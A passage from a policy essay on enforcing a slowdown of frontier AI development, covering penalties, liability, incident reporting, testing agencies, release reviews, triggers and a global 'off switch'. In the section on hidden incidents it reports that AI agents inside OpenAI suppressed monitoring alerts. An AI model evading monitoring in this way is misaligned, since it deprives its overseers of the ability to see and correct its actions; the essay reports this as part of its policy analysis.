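### Prison and the "corporate death penalty"

Personal penalties fall on the people who decided to commit a violation, while fines fall mainly on shareholders, who may not have known about it. Florida is already trying to hold Sam Altman personally liable in a lawsuit over harm to ChatGPT's users, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office. Other executives would learn from the case whether a court might make them pay, although it isn't about pacing.

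The bill from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar to ban superintelligence and pause advanced development goes much further. People who broke it could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty", according to a summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes this penalty as forcing a company to dissolve. The bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress when its sponsors introduced it in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Democrats will control both chambers from January, but the president could still veto the bill.

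In theory, the threat of dissolution would deter almost any company. A 1% chance of losing Anthropic's entire market value of about $1.42 trillion is an expected loss of $14.2 billion, almost three times the largest estimated cost of a six-week delay. But a government might be unwilling to dissolve a company that hospitals, banks and its own agencies depend on. California also has a financial reason to hesitate. AI companies there attracted $366 billion in venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), and the boom helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus.

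Such an extreme penalty can also encourage a company to keep breaking the limit after its first violation, because continuing won't increase the punishment. Penalties that rise with the length and seriousness of a breach give it a reason to stop.

### Liability and insurance

Liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes, so a government doesn't have to choose a safe pace. A developer that thought its next model might cause $50 billion in damage would have a reason to slow down even without a limit. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that SB 53's backers gave up liability provisions to get the law passed.

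Liability works badly for the largest disasters because a company can't lose more than it owns. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $20 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $200 billion, but Anthropic's expected loss can't exceed 1% of its value, or $14.2 billion. It would therefore have no financial reason to spend $20 billion to remove the risk, even though doing so would prevent $200 billion in expected harm. A start-up worth $1 billion would have an expected loss of at most $10 million. Liability also couldn't be enforced after a catastrophe that killed everyone.

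The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed making companies pay punitive damages for smaller accidents that could have become catastrophes. Suppose an AI attack causes $10 million in damage, and one in a thousand such attacks would cause $20 trillion. Punitive damages of $20 billion would make the developer pay for the risk it took while it could still afford to. But American courts would probably reject such a sum. The Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the actual harm, which here would be $100 million. The proposal also depends on the one-in-a-thousand figure, which nobody can estimate reliably.

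Compulsory insurance would make developers pay for risk before an accident. If an insurer thought a developer had a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $100 billion accident, it would charge at least $100 million a year. A developer that halved the risk could save $50 million a year. The insurer would also want to inspect developers, and could refuse to cover any that broke a pacing limit.

However, insurers have no record of AI catastrophes to base prices on, and they could not pay for the largest ones. The American nuclear industry has a partial solution. Reactor operators buy private insurance, and if an accident costs more than the insurance covers, every operator must contribute to a shared fund of roughly $16 billion. A similar fund for AI developers would give each a financial reason to watch the others. But Congress capped the nuclear industry's liability, which weakens the incentive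 to prevent the worst accidents.

Liability and insurance don't directly enforce a limit on pace, because a developer that exceeds the limit but is lucky enough to cause no harm owes no damages. Legislators could strengthen the incentive to comply by making any company that breaks the limit automatically liable for harm from the resulting model.

### Hidden incidents

Heavy penalties give companies a reason to hide what went wrong. Bonta's lawsuit uses OpenAI's own disclosures, including its October report that agents inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts. Other developers may decide to publish less.

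SB 53 requires developers to report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. But failing to report carries the same maximum fine, $1 million, as the violation that a report might reveal. Suppose an incident would show that a company had broken its own safety framework, and the state discovers one in five hidden incidents. If the company reports the incident, it risks a $1 million fine. If it hides the incident, it risks $2 million for the two violations, but its expected fine is only $400,000 because the chance of discovery is 20%. Reporting would be cheaper only if the total fine for a hidden violation were more than five times the fine for a reported one.

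Legislators can widen the gap between penalties for concealed and honestly reported breaches by raising the first or lowering the second. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the secretary would have to consider voluntary disclosure when setting a fine. American aviation goes further, since pilots who promptly report an accidental violation to a confidential programme can usually avoid a penalty. Full immunity would be dangerous for deliberate breaches of a pacing limit, because a developer could exceed the limit to get ahead and then report the breach to escape punishment.

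### Selective punishment

A government can also use its powers against companies it dislikes. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. A federal appeals court upheld the designation 2 to 1 on 25 September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026).

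The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). That reasoning could apply to any developer that controls how its models behave. In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

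The episode is good evidence that a government may use a broad security power against a developer in a policy dispute, and that courts may disagree about whether to stop it. It is weaker evidence about a law with precise limits and fixed penalties. But the company got into trouble for asking for restrictions on how its AI was used, and developers may hesitate to support new powers if cautious companies could become the first targets. OpenAI has also complained of unequal treatment, saying that California singled it out for a problem every major developer has found.

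Arbitrary punishment also weakens deterrence. Suppose a developer has a 50% chance of punishment if it breaks the limit and a 10% chance if it complies. Breaking the limit raises the chance by 40 percentage points, so the sanctions in the dilemma must exceed 5 and 10 points. The thresholds would be 4 and 8 if the developer were never punished for complying. Clear rules, published reasons and quick appeals make wrongful punishment less likely, so smaller penalties are effective.

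### Smaller companies and minimum standards

Fixed fines hit small companies hardest. A fine of $1 million a day would take a start-up's entire annual revenue of $40 million in 40 days. A fine based on revenue is fairer, but a company with dangerous models and few sales would pay little. Blocking the model would work better against such a company.

The policy analyst Adam Thierer fears that strict rules would create "a sort of false baseline of safety", with companies doing the minimum instead of competing to be safest. He also told Reason, in *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), that officials would be more likely to misuse a shutdown power than to use it to stop an emergency. His first objection is stronger for safety tests than for pacing, because a pacing limit is working if every developer goes exactly as fast as it allows.

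### Reassuring companies that want to comply

A company that wants to slow down can benefit from a penalty that also applies to itself. Suppose its own payoffs are those of a stag hunt, but it thinks its rival's are equally likely to be those of a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. A rival with prisoner's dilemma payoffs will race, so the company can be at most 50% confident that its rival will slow down. It needs 67% confidence to slow down itself, so it races.

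An expected penalty above 4 points makes slowing the best choice for both kinds of rival. The company no longer needs to know which kind it faces, and it gets 8 points instead of the 4 it would get if both raced. If enforcement is accurate, a company that slows is never penalized.

A smaller penalty can help as well. An expected penalty of 3 points lowers the company's confidence threshold from 67% to 17%. The company can then slow down if it expects a rival in a stag hunt to do the same, even if it still fears that a rival in the dilemma will race. If a rival in the dilemma expects the company to slow down, it now has a reason to do the same, because racing would gain it 2 points but bring an expected penalty of 3.

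This is why Amodei can reasonably ask for binding rules while doubting that Anthropic should stop alone. But binding rules reassure developers only if they believe the government will enforce the law against everyone. A fine that a regulator negotiates in secret does little to strengthen that belief. An American penalty also can't reassure a company about a Chinese rival that does no business in the United States. The EU can fine or block both American and Chinese developers that sell there, but a developer racing for a decisive lead may be willing to give up its European customers.

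## What must governments build before they need it?

The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could order its AI companies to slow down today with almost no preparation, but that preparation would make the slowdown cheaper and more effective. An unprepared government could use only rules simple enough to enforce immediately. Within the United States, it could tell companies to stop training and use all their chips to serve customers. An agreement with China would be harder to improvise because neither country could confirm that the other was using its chips only to serve customers. Each might therefore have to switch off most of its chips for a time.

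By the earlier estimate, a six-week delay to its next model would cost Anthropic about $1.6 billion in revenue. If it also had to switch off four-fifths of its chips for those six weeks, and its sales fell in proportion, it would lose another $6.2 billion. In the stag hunt, a shutdown that took 3 points off the payoff for slowing together would lower it from 8 to 5, below the 6 from racing alone. Slowing would then no longer be the better choice, however confident a developer was that the others would slow too.

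The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) says governments need three capacities for AI: situational awareness, policy agility and incident response. For a slowdown, governments therefore need tests, incident reports, auditors, legal powers, skilled staff, a way to decide when to act, and contacts abroad. The table compares four governments on some of these.

| | Main testing body | Money and staff | Access to unreleased models | Power to stop a model |
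|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | CAISSI, with the National Security Agency for classified cyber tests | $10 million a year, plus a loan | Voluntary | Improvised, through export controls |
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute | About $80 million to $90 million a year | Voluntary | None at the institute |
| European Union | AI Office of the European Commission | More than 125 staff in 2025, for all its work | Can demand access, but its reach over models kept in-house is unclear | Can restrict or withdraw a model in the EU |
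| China | Several state-backed institutes | No comparable figure | No general duty for research models | Can keep a public service from launching |

### Testing models before release

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began as the AI Safety Institute and later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It took its current name this autumn, when an executive order directed officials to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to Executive Gov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

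According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre makes voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified tests for national security risks and assesses foreign models. Its mandate also includes protecting American technology from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. This duty could conflict with helping to negotiate an international limit.

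By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). Developers often supplied versions with weakened safeguards so that testers could see what the models could do. That month Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements that also allow classified testing.

These tests concentrate on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons. A government pacing AI development would also need to know how much AI speeds up AI research. METR has estimated this at Anthropic, but CAISSI's mandate does not mention it. The AI Futures Project recommends tracking a single index that combines many tests, including some private tests that developers cannot train their models to pass. CAISSI is now consulting on a guide to measuring "uplift", the extra ability people gain from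 using AI, and NIST will take comments until 22 February 2027.

In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing model assessments, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The centre still publishes guidance, and its website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released that month. But American developers need results on American models to decide whether to trust one another.

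Britain's AI Security Institute cannot compel companies to cooperate either, but it seems to have achieved more. Transformer notes that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American centre. These documents may understate the centre's work, since companies need not publish everything it tells them.

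### Incident reports and auditors

In October, CAISSI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing. According to Executive Gov, they include notifying the government and confirming that AI agents are contained before letting them resume work.

The EU's AI Act and California's law both require developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. Chinese rules in force since November 2025 require network operators to report major cybersecurity incidents within hours, but these rules were not written specifically for AI.

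Companies sometimes volunteer important information. Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government first when their models found weaknesses in widely used cryptography, according to their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026). But a company has less reason to volunteer an embarrassing accident. The AI Futures Project also wants companies to disclose how they divide their computing power and whether they have trained models to appear safer than the models are. It doubts that a company would disclose this alone, because doing so could help competitors, so the government may have to require disclosure.

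The government could also choose auditors now. Under the White House accord, each company hires its own auditor by 31 December. The AI Futures Project suggests vetting auditors in advance, agreeing on what they may see, and working out how AI could help them. An AI auditor could examine trade secrets and then have its memory wiped, which is impossible with a human auditor.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, to assess AI developers. These centres already have secure facilities and technical staff. Their government contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on the developers for money.

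### Legal powers

The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, created a voluntary system for models with advanced hacking abilities. The NSA director decides which models exceed a classified threshold. Developers can then give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing.

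Officials finished the details of the White House's AI framework by their August deadline. But *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House would not disclose what the details were, who had seen them or when companies would start using them. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that they were still secret on 10 September, and companies can hardly gain confidence in their rivals from rules they cannot read.

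The US government has already blocked or delayed AI models without a settled procedure for doing so. It used export controls against Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Transformer describes the decision on Anthropic's models as the outcome of a struggle among the president's advisers, in which CAISI's tests had little influence. The episode shows that the government can act quickly, but companies have little idea what will prompt it to act.

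The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would make reviews compulsory. The NSA would have 30 days to examine a model before release and could take 30 more. The company would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations, but could release the model if the government missed its deadline, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

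Because of that last provision, the law's effectiveness depends on staffing. Suppose the NSA could review two models at a time and took 60 days over each. It could finish about 12 a year, so if developers submitted 20, they could release about eight without a completed review.

The bill would control the release of models but not their training, and the other governments' powers also apply mainly to release. The European Commission can order a developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw a model from the EU market. China requires many public AI services to pass a security assessment and register before launch, but its rules exempt research that companies do not offer to the public. A company can therefore obey these laws while using an unreleased model to build the next one. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could impose some limits without Congress, but that creating an agency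 that can compel audits may require a new law.

### Staff and money

CAISSI receives $10 million a year from Congress. A loan brings its 2026 funding to about $15 million, which Transformer says is little more than a sixth of the British institute's funding. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) counts only the $10 million and puts it at about one-eighth. Together, these comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million. The British institute also has more than three times as many staff as CAISSI.

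A bill sponsored by Representative Jay Obernolte would establish the American centre in law and give it $20 million a year, though he thinks it will need closer to $100 million. If each evaluator costs $1 million a year, as guessed earlier, placing six at each of the accord's five AI developers would cost $30 million a year, three times the centre's current annual appropriation.

Recruiting experts is difficult even with more money. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that they can easily earn more in the private sector, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He wants to attract them for temporary "tours of duty".

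The centre has also struggled to keep a director. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over temporarily (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The centre still had no permanent director in November.

### Deciding when to act

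A government that waits until everyone agrees AI has become dangerous will probably act too late. The AI Futures Project warns that by the time people agree AI has fully automated programming, it may already have passed more dangerous milestones.

In an earlier example, capabilities rose by 10 points a month, and researchers could best study the danger between 60 and 80 points. METR took about twelve weeks to estimate how fast Anthropic was improving its models. A government that started a similar review at 60 points would get the result at about 88. To be ready to act at 60, it would have to start at about 32.

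Triggers fixed in advance save some of this time because officials don't have to argue about what a result means after they receive it. They also let developers plan, and make it harder for a favoured company to negotiate an exception. OpenAI complains that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other developers apply comparable standards. A public trigger that applied to every developer would help reduce that uncertainty.

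The EU already has a trigger of this kind. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks. Crossing the threshold brings extra duties but does not require the developer to slow down. A fixed threshold can also become outdated quickly. The research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above this one by mid-2025, though the Commission can change it without a new law.

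Officials will sometimes have to act on weak evidence. Let C be the cost of an unnecessary slowdown and L the harm from failing to slow down when the danger is real. If slowing down would prevent that harm, it is the better choice when the probability of danger is above

C / (C + L)

If the harm would be nine times the cost of a slowdown, the government should act when the probability of harm reaches 10%. If preparation cut the cost of the slowdown by four-fifths, that threshold would fall to about 2%. A government that can slow AI development at low cost can therefore accept more false alarms. It could also set several triggers, with weak evidence leading to an inspection and stronger evidence to a halt in training.

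### Contacts with other governments

Testing bodies cooperate more closely than their governments' public positions suggest. At a summit in India in February, the American delegation rejected global governance of AI in favour of national "AI sovereignty", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). But NIST lists joint work with the British institute and guidance from an international network of testing bodies. The US government also briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency on the new cryptographic weaknesses, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026).

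China was not a founding member of that network. In 2025 it set up the China AI Safety and Development Association to deal with foreign institutes, but the association is a group of universities and research bodies that has no power to regulate companies. China's most direct official channel to Washington on AI accidents is the hotline agreed in September. Before setting a joint limit, the two governments would need to agree on tests that both trusted.

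### Trying out limits early

The AI Futures Project wants governments and companies to test all its proposed limits, so that working versions are ready when someone needs them. It thinks the most useful trial would reserve 5% to 20% of each company's computing power for published safety research.

The trial would produce useful safety research even if nobody ordered a slowdown. It would also help settle how much code companies may keep secret and show how much the published work improved capabilities, which officials would need to know before raising the share.

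A trial could also measure how well auditors detect cheating. A company could mislabel 20 research jobs, with the government's knowledge, and see how many the auditors found. The detection rate matters because, in the earlier example, a developer's confidence threshold rose from 50% to 91% when the chance of early detection fell from 80% to 50%. A small trial would give only a rough estimate of this rate. If auditors found 16 of the 20 jobs, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%.

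Governments can also test auditing without imposing a limit. Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), an opinion article, reports that Meta has pledged to use most of its computing power to serve people, and calls for every developer to promise at least 75%. It cites an estimate that developers now use less than 40% of theirs to run their models. The article argues that evaluators under the White House accord could check compliance without a new agency. This seems optimistic, because the accord's controls concern dangerous behaviour, not how companies divide their computing power. Auditing Meta's pledge would be an inexpensive way to find out whether the evaluators can do it.

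### Paying to keep options open

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock argue more generally that governments should build the capacity to regulate AI before deciding how much to regulate it. They think leaving safety to the market would neglect harms that companies do not pay for, while strict precautionary rules could drive development abroad and would have to target risks that nobody yet understands.

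Their case rests on five assumptions. AI may transform society within about ten years, its benefits will probably outweigh its risks, and nobody knows exactly when it will arrive or how best to govern it. Some governance will eventually be necessary, and the institutions for it take a long time to build. The last assumption is crucial because a government that could set up a competent testing agency in a month could wait. CAISSI's search for staff and a director suggests that it takes much longer.

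Winter and Bullock recommend powers to gather information, protection for whistleblowers, secure channels between allies, testing before release, and legal definitions that agencies can update quickly. They expect these measures to cost taxpayers some money but place only a negligible burden on companies.

The spending on preparation is easy to justify. Suppose $100 million a year would let companies keep serving customers during a six-week international slowdown that would otherwise force them to switch off four-fifths of their chips. This would save Anthropic $6.2 billion in sales, so the spending would break even if the chance of needing the slowdown were about 1.6% a year, or 3.2% if the preparations had only a 50% chance of working. The calculation leaves out the benefits to other companies and to customers, but it also counts all lost sales as a loss to society.

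The claim about companies is less convincing, because testing can be expensive for them. If Anthropic had a finished model that would add 20% to its revenue, waiting 30 days for a mandatory review would cost it about $1.1 billion. The cost would be much lower if government testers worked alongside the company's own before the model was finished.

Winter and Bullock go too far when they also argue that almost anything a government can do to improve the odds even slightly is worthwhile. Governments must choose between measures, and a badly designed power could make the odds worse.

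### A global off switch

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) calls on governments to prepare an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure to halt dangerous AI development and use worldwide, possibly for decades. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that considers human extinction the likely result of building superintelligence soon.

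The switch could have several levels, each stopping different activities for a different length of time. A first version might cover only the United States. Governments would have to decide who could order its use, who would carry out the order, and which parts to build well in advance. Barnett and Scher offer this mostly as a list of research questions.

Some people who want an eventual halt to AI development argue that even those who disagree should want the ability to stop. Governments could lose that ability if developers release the weights of sufficiently capable models, because people could then keep running them on computers that no government monitors. Governments therefore need to build the ability to stop before dangerous models spread.

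Whoever controlled the off switch could use it to dominate everyone else. Barnett and Scher argue that a treaty with equal obligations would be less likely to lead to authoritarian rule than a halt imposed by one country after it had won the race. The comparison is persuasive, but they still rate the off switch as having a medium risk of locking in a bad political order.

### Capture and concentrated power

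Similar worries apply to the smaller powers governments are already creating. The NSA sets the threshold for dangerous models and also decides which models exceed it. The Federation of American Scientists objects that nobody outside the NSA can catch the agency's mistakes. It proposes that research centres assess the tests while government agencies keep the final decision. It also wants published criteria for the "trusted partners" that get early access to models, since otherwise nobody can check whether a company deserved to be chosen.

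Political pressure is also a danger. In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Some people told the Associated Press that the centre could gain influence and money by being closer to the president, while critics feared that officials would alter or suppress its findings. The evidence so far favours the critics, since the centre has stopped publishing assessments and a director was removed partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic.

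Legislators can limit this danger by defining the powers narrowly. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes independent tests for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the others. Under this proposal, the government could block a model only for those risks, with safeguards against favouritism. But the fourth risk could cover almost any frontier model, so legislators would need to set a threshold for how much research a model can automate before the government may block it.

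Companies can also gain influence over their inspectors. Karpf points out that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Many evaluators will eventually apply to join the company if they earn a fifth of what the employees beside them do, but the money to match those salaries may come from the company's investors. He compares the likely result to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose fraud at its client Enron.

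Public funding and a waiting period before evaluators can join a developer would reduce the risk of capture but not remove it, because the government needs people with the same rare skills as the companies. The remaining risk is a better reason to have several assessors who can contradict one another than to have none, since without assessors the companies would be the only judges of their own models.

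### Acting too early, or paying for defence instead

Rules written too early may target the wrong things. Amodei says this is why Anthropic at first supported only transparency laws and similar measures. In 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the main risks would take or how to test for them, so detailed rules might have created paperwork without addressing the real dangers. By June 2026 he thought the evidence was strong enough for binding rules, and worried that governments were at least a year behind.

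This objection applies much more to permanent restrictions than to the capacities described here. A government can hire testers and collect incident reports without knowing which limit it will eventually choose. Where it must write a number into law, it can let an agency update that number, though this gives the agency more power.

Another objection is that the money should first go to defences that work no matter who builds dangerous AI. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, calls this "defensive acceleration". Secure hospitals and power grids are useful even if all coordination fails. Gottheimer wants CISA to have enough staff and funding to help protect such infrastructure.

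But defence already gets far more money than CAISSI. Senate appropriators recommended about $2.68 billion for CISA in November, and even $100 million for CAISSI would be less than 4% of that. Barnett and Scher also doubt that defence can always keep up, because some weapons, such as biological ones, may be easier to make than to defend against.

Defence can make coordination harder. In the stag hunt, suppose better defences add 1 point to every outcome in which somebody races. Slowing alone is then worth 1, racing alone 7, and racing together 5, while slowing together is still worth 8. Everyone is safer than before if coordination fails, but each side now needs to be 80% confident that the other will slow down, up from 67%, for slowing down to be worth the risk.
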